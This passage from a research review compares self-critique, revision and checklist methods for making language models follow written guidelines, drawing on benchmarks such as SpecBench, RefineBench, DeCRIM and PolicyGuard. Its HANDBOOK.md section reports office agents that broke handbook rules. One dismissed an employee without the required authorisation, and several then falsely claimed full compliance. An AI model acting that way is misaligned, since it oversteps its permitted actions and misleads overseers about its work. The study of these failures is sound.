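In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3-14B scored 57.32 in this mode, 0.65 points less than with Self-Refine, and used about one twenty-fourth as many tokens as Self-Refine. Compared with a single ordinary draft, thinking mode used about 100 extra tokens for each point gained, and Self-Refine used about 5,300.

Even that small lead for Self-Refine depends on the scoring formula. Self-Refine followed more of the behavioural rules, while thinking mode more often followed all the safety rules, so raising the offset above 0.3 shifts the comparison towards thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues consider any offset from 0.2 to 0.5 reasonable. At 0.5, the published figures imply scores of about 60.6 for Self-Refine and 60.9 for thinking mode.

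Self-Refine beat the best of 15 drafts, but the comparison matched only the number of complete answers. Self-Refine also writes critiques, and it used as many tokens as about 40 Qwen drafts. The selection method was also imperfect. A reward model, a separately trained scorer, picked the best draft, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it gave more weight to content than to safety. SpecBench therefore leaves open whether self-critique beats well-chosen fresh drafts when both use the same number of tokens.

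In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested seven methods on mathematics problems and compared each with repeated sampling and voting that used the same number of tokens, counting every token produced, including critiques. The tests used small versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions from each of two problem sets.

None of the methods reliably beat sampling. Methods in which the model inspected its own output scored below sampling in all 18 comparisons, though only some of the differences were statistically reliable. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always made the model reflect and retry still trailed sampling by 3.6 to 10.1 points.

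Mirzaei also tested judging separately from writing. He took eight answers and either asked the model to pick the best or used the most common one. With the smallest model, picking was worse than using the most common answer by 8.0 points on one set and 11.3 on the other. With the largest, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Larger models were therefore better at choosing, but rewriting remained a poor use of tokens.

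These results don't transfer directly to guidelines, because voting doesn't work for open-ended prose.

### Align3: checking inside the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a cheaper method, Align3, which applies the guideline in three steps while the model is still thinking:

1. The model first reasons about the behavioural rules, to make the answer as useful and complete as possible.
2. When it is about to stop thinking, the method inserts the safety rules and has the model adjust its reasoning to remove any risks.
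3. Just before the answer, the model audits its plan against all the rules and fills any gaps.

The model then writes one answer. Align3 includes a review, but it isn't a self-critique loop in the usual sense because there is no finished draft to criticise. It scored 62.92, 5.60 points above ordinary thinking mode, and used 282 extra tokens. Nearly all the improvement was in safety.

The extra tokens alone can't explain this. Another method, MoreThink, made the model keep thinking whenever it would have stopped, and used 1,837 tokens, almost exactly as many as Align3. It scored 57.30, no better than ordinary thinking mode. Unlike MoreThink, Align3 reminds the model of particular rules at particular points.

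When steps were removed, the score was between 58.70 and 59.44 with any single step and between 60.85 and 61.98 with two. Adding the audit after the other two steps raised the score by 0.94 points. Putting it first gave 60.61 or 60.81, depending on the order of the other two, which is lower than with no audit, so the audit seems to need the other steps' output to check. Swapping the behavioural and safety steps lowered the score by only 0.43 points, so their order hardly matters.

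A model could satisfy more rules by giving worse information. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in a small check of factual correctness on the biochemistry and health prompts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Correctness rose from 45.7% to 48.0% in biochemistry and from 66.3% to 70.7% in health.

The choice of model can matter more than any of these methods. Without a loop, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on SpecBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 74.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.1. GPT-5.4 followed all the safety rules in 96.8% of its answers but followed only 84.1% of the behavioural rules, so it would gain more from checking its answers against the behavioural rules.

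### RefineBench: revising with and without the checklist

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. The model gives a first answer and then has four turns to revise it, and GPT-4.1 judges every item after each turn. The main score measures how often an answer satisfies every item on its checklist.

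In the unaided version, the model never sees the checklist and decides for itself whether to continue. Scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points from the first turn to the fifth, and 20 of the 34 models finished below their starting score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final score, at 31.3%. Its joint compliance, the share of answers that satisfied every item, rose by 1.8 points, but the share of individual items it satisfied fell by 1.1 points.

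Law was a partial exception. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while gains in science and mathematics were small at best.

Lee and colleagues then supplied more information before each revision. In one version the model saw the whole checklist, and in another it learned which items its last answer had failed:

| Information for the revisions | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
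|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any revision | 4.7% | 29.5% |
| None | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The failed items | 69.7% | 94.7% |

Claude Opus 4.1 did even better with the failed items. Its joint compliance rose from 18.7% to 81.7% after one revision and reached 98.4% by the fifth turn. Small models gained much less. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 1.4% to 30.1%.

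Gemini's rise from 29.5% to 75.8% (third row of the table) combines the effect of reviewing an answer against its rules with the effect of learning what a good answer contains, because the model wrote its first answer without the rules. Most of the problems came with a reference answer and no checklist, so Lee and colleagues had models generate the checklist from the reference answer and then corrected it by hand. A checklist made this way can reveal part of the solution. Separating the two effects would require showing the model the checklist before its first answer.

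A further experiment suggests that information is the main cause of the improvement. When Lee and colleagues disclosed only half of the items, the models fixed the disclosed items accurately but still struggled with the rest. If a second look were enough by itself, the undisclosed items should have improved too.

The difference between the last two rows is easier to interpret. Gemini scored 19 points higher when it was told which items had failed than when it was shown the whole list. But GPT-4.1 both gave that feedback and set the final score, so some of the gain may come from satisfying GPT-4.1 in particular. In a comparison with human experts, GPT-4.1 was right about 90% of the time.

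Telling a model which rules it broke doesn't always work this well. *CCTU* (2026) tests models that use software tools under complex constraints and receive detailed feedback on violations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors, every other model corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%.

RefineBench closely imitates a user who explains what they want only after seeing a draft. Requests for refinement are common, making up about 10% of 159,134 queries in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. SpecBench is closer to the situation of a company that has written its guideline in advance. Over 15 rounds, one model gained a total of 7 points and the other lost 9. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scores, so the difference between their gains doesn't measure the value of the missing information.

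### DeepSeek-R1's changing rates

Lee and colleagues also published turn-by-turn data for DeepSeek-R1, which can be used to test the two-rate model's assumption that the repair and break rates stay constant. They describe the units as answers, but the figures fit individual checklist items. The figures imply that about 45% of the units were correct at the start, which is close to DeepSeek-R1's item score of 44.8%, whereas only 8.1% of its complete answers satisfied every item.

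| Checklist items | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied before and after | 42.7% | 25.0% |
| Satisfied before, failed after | 2.6% | 19.1% |
| Failed before, satisfied after | 1.4% | 8.1% |
| Failed before and after | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| Break rate per item | 5.7% | 43.3% |
| Repair rate per item | 2.6% | 14.5% |

The break rate for the first revision is 2.6 divided by 45.3, the percentage of items that the first answers satisfied. The repair rate is 1.4 divided by 54.7, the percentage they did not satisfy. In the second revision, the break rate rose more than sevenfold and the repair rate more than fivefold, and the share of satisfied items fell from 44.1% to 33.1%. If the rates had stayed constant, it would have fallen only to about 43.0%. In the last two revisions, at most about 4% of items changed status, so the rates must have dropped again.

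Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after its first turn and used fewer phrases associated with checking its work. That may explain why the first revision changed so little, but it doesn't explain the large changes in the second.

The share of perfect answers barely changed in the second revision, going from 8.5% to 8.6%. If each satisfied item had independently had a 43% chance of being broken, an answer with ten satisfied items would have had only about a 0.3% chance of keeping them all. The broken items were probably concentrated in answers that already failed at least one item.

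### Newer models and rules that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found much larger unaided gains on a task made entirely of exact rules. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the model chooses true or false for each variable in a logical formula. Each clause of the formula works like a rule, and an answer is correct only if it satisfies every clause. The first prompt contains the whole formula. After answering, the model reviews and revises its answer once, without help.

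The repair and break rates here follow from the published shares of changed answers:

| Model | First answer correct | After one review | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

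Finding values that satisfy a large formula is hard, but checking one clause at a time is easy. The models rarely changed right answers to wrong ones, which suggests that they could usually tell when an answer was already right. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong answers. Its accuracy still rose, from 11.0% to 13.5%, because so few of its original answers were right.

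Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BBEH, a benchmark of many kinds of reasoning task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how easy answers to each kind of task were to verify. The rank correlation between this rating and the average gain from review was 0.65, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. Tasks that needed more reasoning also tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.54.

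Review was riskier on tasks without a clear standard of correctness. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its clues, it replaced them in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved, so the problem was limited to one model on one task. A developer could watch for it by counting how often a review changes the answer.

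The SAT gains are impressive, but Stav and colleagues didn't compare the review with a second fresh attempt, which would also have taken one extra model call. A SAT clause is also far more explicit than a rule about calm and plain writing, so the result is most relevant to guidelines whose rules a model can check one by one with little interpretation.

Turning a general request for critique into such a list can help. In *RubricRefine* (2026), the model breaks the requirements for code that uses tools into separate criteria and checks the code against them before it runs. This beat Self-Refine's less structured critique on every model tested. The advantage disappeared on a benchmark made up mostly of single-step tasks, and the method did harm when the documentation behind the criteria was wrong.

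### Does an automated search keep the critique?

Developers usually decide in advance how many critiques and revisions a loop will have. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines*, instead use a program to search for the steps. The program starts with one simple prompt. It can rewrite a prompt, add a stage that revises the previous stage's output, or split one prompt into two consecutive stages. It tries changes on example tasks with known scores and selects a pipeline, which then runs on the test questions without feedback.

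One of the test sets was IFBench, the benchmark of unusual but checkable instructions. Because the instructions are part of the question, every method has all the rules from the start:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Calls | GPT-4.1 mini | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple prompt | 38.67% | 1 | 37.33% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 47.67% | up to 7 | 42.33% | up to 7 |
| Search without splitting | 42.33% | 1 | 38.67% | 1 |
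| Search with splitting | 47.67% | 2 | 42.33% | 3 |

Self-Refine raised compliance by 9 points for Qwen and 5 for GPT. Zhou and Cheng also tested it on four other benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and questions about documents. Both models gained less on all four, and on two of them one model's score fell. This supports the suggestion that self-critique works better for following instructions than for solving problems where the model may not know the answer.

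Yet the search reached the same IFBench scores with fewer calls, and none of the pipelines it selected for this benchmark had a separate critique step. When it couldn't split prompts, it kept a single call for each model and added long instructions about planning and checking to the prompt. With splitting, Qwen's first stage listed the constraints, looked for conflicts between them and chose how to resolve them, and the second wrote the answer. GPT's first stage analysed the question and made a plan, the second wrote a full answer, and the third revised it using detailed reminders about format, without a written critique beforehand.

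These pipelines do most of their rule-checking before drafting. Align3 also benefited from reasoning about the rules before answering, though it left its full audit until the end. When a guideline is available from the start, developers should therefore try a planning step before adding several rounds of critique.

The search could have missed a critique stage that helps models follow instructions. It ran for at most 20 steps, and an added stage had to improve the results on just three examples to be considered further. A critique that helped one answer in ten would often fail that test by chance. Zhou and Cheng also didn't equalise the number of tokens, so a two-call pipeline with long prompts and long analyses may save less compute than it saves in calls.

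## Which violations does a model miss in its own answer?

Some loops revise an answer only when the critique reports a violation. If the critique passes an answer that breaks a rule (a false approval), the loop usually ends with the violation still in place.

### Real requests, checked one rule at a time

In *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (2024), Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues tested critiques on rules that ordinary people had set. They collected requests that users had typed into AI assistants and split each one into a task and a list of rules. The resulting benchmark, RealInstruct, has 302 test requests with 1,055 rules. Only 6.3% of these rules belong to one of the 25 types in IFEval, the standard test of checkable rules, and 11 of those types don't appear in RealInstruct.

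Ferraz and colleagues compared critics by asking several models whether answers written by Mistral 7B or Vicuna 7B followed their rules, using 982 rules in total. The researchers used their own labels as the standard. The answers followed 81.4% of the rules, so a critic that approved everything would be right 81.4% of the time without finding a violation. The researchers therefore also report F1 on the broken rules alone, on a scale from 0 to 100.

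| Critic | F1 on broken rules |
|---|---|
| Approves every rule | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 10.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9 |
| Reports every rule as broken | 31.4 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts | 39.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.5 |
| Second pool of human annotators | 66.9 |
| First pool of human annotators | 75.9 |

Mistral did worse than a critic that calls every rule broken. The score combines misses with false alarms, so it isn't a miss rate. If GPT-4 Turbo made equal numbers of each, its score of 65.5 would mean that it missed about a third of the broken rules and that about a third of the violations it reported were false alarms. Vicuna approved nearly everything, while Mistral's verdicts looked more random than lenient. Mistral judged its own answers in some cases and Vicuna's answers in others, and the table doesn't separate the two, so it can't show whether self-bias played a part.

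Agreement between the human annotators was also surprisingly low. Cohen's kappa between the two pools of annotators was 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also included the researchers' own labels, was 0.61. Some of the disagreement is no doubt due to carelessness, but some comes from the rules. Two people can read the same post and disagree about whether its tone is "funny and mean". A critique can't reliably find violations of a rule like that until someone makes the rule more specific.

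### What a weak critique does to the loop

DeCRIM stands for "decompose, critique and refine". The model first answers the request. It then lists the rules in the request, and a critic checks the answer against each one. If the critic reports a broken rule, the model revises the answer, and the cycle repeats up to ten times. The drafting prompt already included an instruction to follow all the rules, which largely avoids the late-instruction problem that Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine.

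Mistral 7B wrote and revised all the answers. Ferraz and colleagues varied who listed the rules and who checked them, and measured joint compliance:

| Rule list | Critic | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (draft only) | None | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral's | Mistral | 75.2% (−1.6) | 60.1% (0.0) |
| Mistral's | Trained Mistral | 80.5% (+3.7) | 60.8% (+0.7) |
| True list | Mistral | 78.5% (+1.7) | 62.3% (+2.2) |
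| True list | Trained Mistral | 82.4% (+5.6) | 64.9% (+4.8) |
| True list | Ideal critic | 93.7% (+16.9) | 80.4% (+20.3) |

Each figure is for the best round, chosen afterwards, which overstates the loop's benefit. Even so, Mistral gained nothing when it did every job itself. Giving it the true list of rules helped a little, because a rule missing from the list is never checked. A company with a written guideline would already have such a list. Most of the remaining gain came from better critics.

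On IFEval, the ideal critic was the program that checks the rules, so its verdicts were reliable. On RealInstruct, it was GPT-4 Turbo, which also judged the final answers. Some of the 16.9 points may therefore come from fitting the answers to that judge's standards. RefineBench has the same problem.

Ferraz and colleagues blame Mistral's poor result on critiques that flagged good answers for unnecessary editing and missed bad ones. The scores for individual rules fit this explanation. On RealInstruct, the share of rules followed rose from 88.6% to 88.9% while joint compliance fell. This can happen when revision fixes some violations in answers that still break other rules, and introduces violations into answers that had followed every rule. But joint compliance fell by only about five requests out of 302.

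In another test, the model wrote a fresh answer after each rejection instead of revising the old one. With ideal critics, joint compliance reached 92.8% on RealInstruct and 81.7% on IFEval, almost the same as with revision. With Mistral as the critic, working from its own list of rules, it was 76.2% and 59.9%, slightly below the draft. In this experiment, the quality of the critic mattered far more than whether the model revised its answer or started over.

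### Which kinds of rule are hard to check?

Ferraz and colleagues read the answers that broke rules and noticed that numbers, negations and long lists of rules often caused trouble, but they didn't count how often. A broken rule in a draft also doesn't show that the model would miss the violation when critiquing it. There are still reasons to expect some rules to be harder to check than others.

Counts are hard to check because no single sentence contains the error. The kettle notice in the earlier example looked fine, but it had 34 words and the limit was 30. A model has to count every word to find the violation.

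When an instruction forbids something, the model has to search its answer for that thing during the critique. One user asked for a Twitter post with no hashtags, and GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B all included at least one. GPT-4 Turbo's was "#NoTagNeeded". Hashtags are so common in Twitter posts that a quick review could easily miss them.

An answer can break a rule about position even when it contains all the right words. Suppose a notice about a kettle must end with "Thank you for your patience." If a revision adds a phone number after that sentence, a critique that only checks whether the sentence is present will approve the notice.

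Conditional rules require several decisions. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a test of office agents, includes a company rule that a manager must approve, in a particular chat channel, any unresolved accounting item over $5,000. To check one item, the agent has to compare the amount with the threshold, find the approval and confirm that a manager wrote it. For one $7,500 item, the approval came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Exceptions add another step. In a different task, an email from the handbook's author overrides the handbook wherever the two conflict, so an agent that checks only the handbook will reach the wrong verdict.

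A critique is more likely to make at least one error when it checks a long list of rules. Suppose its errors are independent, and it has a 2% chance of a false alarm on each rule. With 20 rules, it will report at least one false violation in about 33% of fully compliant answers. If it catches each real violation 80% of the time, it will catch all of them in only 51% of answers that contain three.

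Neither Ferraz and colleagues nor Panavas and colleagues report miss rates for counts, negations or positions. Researchers have measured false approvals in puzzles with formal rules, and some of those rules resemble these types. An arithmetic target is a bit like a count, the conditions for a legal move are like conditional rules, and a graph-colouring problem contains many prohibitions.

### Plans, colourings and sums

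In the planning puzzle Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Each action has preconditions. For example, to pick up a block, the hand must be empty and the block must have nothing on top of it. A plan is valid if every action meets its preconditions and the blocks end up in the required stacks.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 of these puzzles. Under a separate prompt, GPT-4 also checked each plan and explained any fault, and the loop continued until it approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. GPT-4 solved 40% of the puzzles with a single plan and 55% with its own critique. GPT-4 solved 88% when a program that verifies plans exactly replaced the critique.

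GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false-approval rate of 84%. This rate overstates how often GPT-4 misses a fault in any one plan, because the loop stopped at the first approval and the count excludes invalid plans that GPT-4 had correctly rejected earlier. Of the 92 plans it approved, 38 (41%) were invalid, which is a more useful figure for someone running this loop.

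Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added three more puzzles and measured GPT-4's verdicts on larger sets of proposed solutions. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, each point needs a colour and no two linked points may share one. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but gives the actions and objects misleading names.

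| Task | Invalid solutions approved | Valid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

They then ran the loop on 100 problems of each kind, for up to 15 rounds, and compared it with a sound checker that reported the first error in each solution:

| Task | One answer | With self-critique | With sound checker |
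|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |

GPT-4 rarely approved a bad colouring, but only because it rejected almost everything, accepting 5 of 118 valid colourings. At that rate, if 16 of 100 first answers are right, on average fewer than one of those 16 would pass the first critique. A low miss rate is therefore of little use unless the false-alarm rate is also low.

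The written critiques also contained errors. In graph colouring, they often cited edges that didn't exist and misstated the colours of vertices, while overlooking the real conflict. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes evaluated an expression correctly but still gave the wrong verdict. When every expression equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but approved only 79.1%.

The Blocksworld figures also show how a modest miss rate adds up over repeated rounds. The critic approves 18.6% of invalid plans and has up to 15 chances to do so on each puzzle. If the model never produced a valid plan and each verdict were independent, the critic would approve an invalid one within 15 rounds about 95% of the time. Extra rounds therefore create more opportunities to approve a bad answer as well as to write a good one.

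A sound checker removes this problem. Stechly and colleagues found that much of its benefit came from recognising a valid solution. They gave GPT-4 the original prompt up to 15 times, stopping when the checker accepted an answer. GPT-4 solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems, 40% of the graph colouring problems, 68% of the Blocksworld puzzles and 9% of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind later got much better results from self-critique on the same puzzle. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), they used models from 2024 and a critique prompt that required a check of every action. On Blocksworld with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a sound checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma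 2 27B, a smaller model, didn't improve on this puzzle.

The planning prompt already contained the puzzle's rules, so the critique didn't supply missing instructions. Bohnet and colleagues don't compare the loop with an equal number of fresh plans, but extra attempts alone would not have been enough, because the model also had to recognise a valid plan. Most of its remaining errors were approvals of invalid plans, and it very rarely rejected a valid one. These results, together with the high scores that Stav and colleagues reported for logical formulas in 2026, suggest that GPT-4's failures did not reflect a permanent limit on models' ability to check formal rules.

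### Current agents under a written policy

Compliance with company policies is harder to check than puzzle answers, because the evidence is scattered across conversations and files. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested current models on the airline part of τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings. In 24 of the 50 tasks, the policy requires the agent to refuse. In the other 26, the agent should act, but only after the required steps, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. A task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts.

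GPT 5.4 solved 46% of the tasks without a review. When it had to review each change against the policy and a checklist before making it, it solved 50%. When a separate call to GPT 5.4 did the review with the same material, it solved 58%. The whole difference came from the refusal tasks. The agent solved 18 of these without a review, 20 with its own review and 24 with the separate one. All three versions solved 5 of the 26 tasks that required action. These are small numbers, and Kang and colleagues tried the self-review on only one model.

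They also recorded how often the separate reviewer let through a change in a task that called for refusal. They compared a reviewer that had only the policy text with one that also had a checklist for the action in question. GPT 5.4 had prepared the checklists in advance for all three agents. The reviewer was always the same model as the agent:

| Model | Missed with policy text | Missed with checklist added |
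|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 25 | 1 of 19 |

Overall, the reviewers missed 15 of 38 such changes (39%) with the policy text and 2 of 37 (5%) with the checklist. Kang and colleagues counted every attempted change in a refusal task as a violation, though some may not have been. The checklist also made two reviewers stricter. Sonnet blocked 37% of all changes instead of 14%, and Gemini blocked 58% instead of 38%. GPT 5.4, however, blocked fewer changes with the checklist (44% instead of 59%) and still missed none, so greater strictness can't explain its improvement.

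The original policy was still useful alongside the checklist. When GPT 5.4 had only the checklist and had to block a change if any item was unmet, it again missed no violations but blocked 60% of changes. The agent's success rate in single attempts at the action tasks was 29% instead of 44%. According to Kang and colleagues, the full policy helps the reviewer see when an item doesn't apply. Someone who turns conditional rules into a list can easily leave out the conditions.

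A reviewer also needs to see the evidence. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation and left only the policy and the records of earlier actions, the agent failed in all 104 attempts at the action tasks. Without the conversation, the reviewer could not tell whether the customer had confirmed anything.

HANDBOOK.md is a harder test with longer guidelines. Its 65 tasks put an agent in a simulated company with files, email and chat, and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages that governs the work. Programs then check 824 criteria, including whether the agent did anything the handbook forbids. On the July 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, meeting every criterion in 36.2% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 met every criterion in 21.9% of its attempts and failed at most one in about 46%.

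Panavas and colleagues did not add a critique step, but the agents often checked their own work. Three of the failures were of quite different kinds.

In a pharmacy task, the handbook required laboratory results no more than six months old. The result on file was from 29 September 2025 and the task took place on 30 March 2026, so the result was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened the file, although the file name included the date. It sent the request to the insurer and then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

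Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the $7,500 approval, found the message and looked up five people's profiles to learn who had written it. Although it had all the facts it needed, it reasoned about them incorrectly, mistaking the junior analyst's account for the finance controller's, and cleared the item.

GPT-5.5 received an email ordering it to dismiss an employee. The handbook allowed this only with written authorisation from one of two named people, and the sender was neither. In one attempt, the agent searched for the authorisation and correctly concluded that there was none, but this critique did not stop it from carrying out the dismissal.

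In almost every failed attempt, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. A company therefore can't rely on such a statement as a compliance check. Panavas and colleagues found these patterns by reading the records and don't say how common each one was. More reasoning effort raised Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7.

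### Designing the critique prompt

Checking rules one at a time helps a model detect which ones its answer broke. In tests by Ferraz and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 on broken rules was 48.5 when it reasoned about all of a request's rules together and 65.5 when it reasoned about each separately. The cost of checking the whole set rose from $4.10 to $8.30.

Reasoning before the verdict helps too. GPT-4 Turbo scored 54.8 when it checked rules separately but gave its verdicts immediately, nearly 11 points lower than with reasoning. Reasoning first raised Mistral 7B's score from 11.4 to 21.9.

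However, what the reasoning has to cover matters a great deal. Bohnet and colleagues tried increasingly detailed critique prompts with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 Blocksworld puzzles with three to seven blocks. The model's first plans were valid about 56% of the time.

| What the critique prompt contains | Valid plans after ten rounds | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| A request to verify the plan by reasoning step by step | 57.5% | 3,400 |
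| An instruction to verify every action | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also: state each action's preconditions, check them, write down the new position | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also: the full rules of the puzzle | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Also: eight worked examples | 79.7% | 6,300 |

A general request to reason gained almost nothing, apparently because the model approved plans too readily. Every puzzle needs at least two calls, one for the plan and one for the critique, so an average of 3.4 means that the model usually approved a plan within the first two rounds, although 44% of its first plans were invalid. The biggest improvement came from making it write down the position after each action, so that it could check the next action's preconditions against that position. A similar instruction for a word limit would be to number the words.

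Voting reduced false approvals further. Taking the majority verdict of five critiques per plan raised the score from 79.7% to 84.6%, but the loop needed 14,000 calls. Two critiques per plan scored 84.5% with 12,200 calls. Bohnet and colleagues treated a tie as a rejection, so both critiques had to approve the plan. That rule suits a critic whose usual mistake is approving invalid plans, but it would be a bad choice for GPT-4 on graph colouring, where the usual mistake was rejecting valid answers.

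In *Rule-Guided Feedback*, Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) assigned solving and critique to separate copies of GPT-4. The critic, acting as a teacher, compared each answer with a written list of rules and named any rules the answer broke, without revealing the solution. The solver could ask questions and had up to five turns.

| Task | Plain prompt | Best alternative | Rule-Guided Feedback |
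|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in one move | 36.4% | 57.2% | 62.6% |
| Questions about a table | 71.1% | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| Sonnet with set rhymes and words | 62.0% | 79.6% | 89.4% |
| School arithmetic | 51.0% | 90.1% | 93.1% |
| Everyday reasoning | 73.0% | 83.4% | 94.9% |

The sonnet task is the closest to guideline compliance, because a sonnet must have 14 lines, a fixed rhyme scheme and three given words. But the table doesn't show how well GPT-4 finds violations by itself, because on some tasks an external program checked the answer and passed its result to the teacher. When Diallo and colleagues removed this help, the accuracy of the teacher's evaluations fell by 8.5% and undetected violations rose by 12%. Removing the solver's questions lowered accuracy by 15% on average. The solver also sometimes failed to revise, repeating an answer that the teacher had just rejected.

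A cruder way to prevent false approvals is to forbid approval. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-chat draft a plan for a software project, name exactly three flaws in it and then fix them. They required three flaws to prevent an empty critique. The revised plan won all ten comparisons with the draft, but every trial used the same task, and GPT-5-chat was also the judge.

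The method must raise false alarms whenever an answer has fewer than three flaws. It raises three on a draft that complies with every rule, and it misses at least two violations in a draft that has five. Freeman and colleagues didn't test it on drafts that already complied, but the two-rate model suggests the effect. In the earlier example with a repair rate of 42% and a break rate of 5%, the critique flagged 60% of non-compliant answers and 25% of compliant ones. If it flags every answer and revision works as well as before, the repair rate rises to 70%, but the break rate rises to 20%.

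| Compliance of the drafts | After one ordinary round | After one round with forced flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 61.1% | 73.6% |
| 80% | 84.4% | 78.0% |

Forced criticism could thus help when guidelines are long and drafts rarely satisfy them, and do harm once most drafts comply. The estimate favors forced criticism because it assumes that the three flaws always include the real violations. Asking the model for a verdict on every rule, with evidence, also prevents an empty critique, but allows the model to conclude that the answer follows every rule.

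## Why do revisions fail when every violation is correctly reported?

A self-critique loop can fail because the critique misses violations or because the revision doesn't fix them. These failures are hard to tell apart when the same model does both jobs. For *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, a team at Shenzhen University replaced the model's critique with a deterministic checker that reports every remaining violation after each draft, so any failure that persists comes from the revision.

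### Nineteen models with a perfect critic

The team tested 19 models on three families of writing tasks, with 480 tasks in each. Exact-length tasks set a word count between 10 and 500 and list three to five words or phrases that the text must contain. Tasks on required words and positions require certain words to appear, to stand at a set place in the text or to end particular sentences, and most also fix the number of words or sentences. Combined tasks fix the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

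The model writes a draft and can then revise it up to eight times. For a length task, the checker's report gives the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The run stops at the first draft that satisfies every rule. The checker also determines the final score, so the feedback and the score are always consistent.

Each cell below gives joint compliance for the first draft and then at the end of the run. The last column averages the three final scores.

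| Model | Exact length | Required words and positions | Combined rules | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
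| GLM-5.2 | 3.8% → 68.5% | 46.7% → 58.8% | 85.8% → 99.8% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% → 88.1% | 16.0% → 42.9% | 56.9% → 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% → 43.0% | 47.3% → 65.4% | 91.9% → 98.5% | 69.0% |
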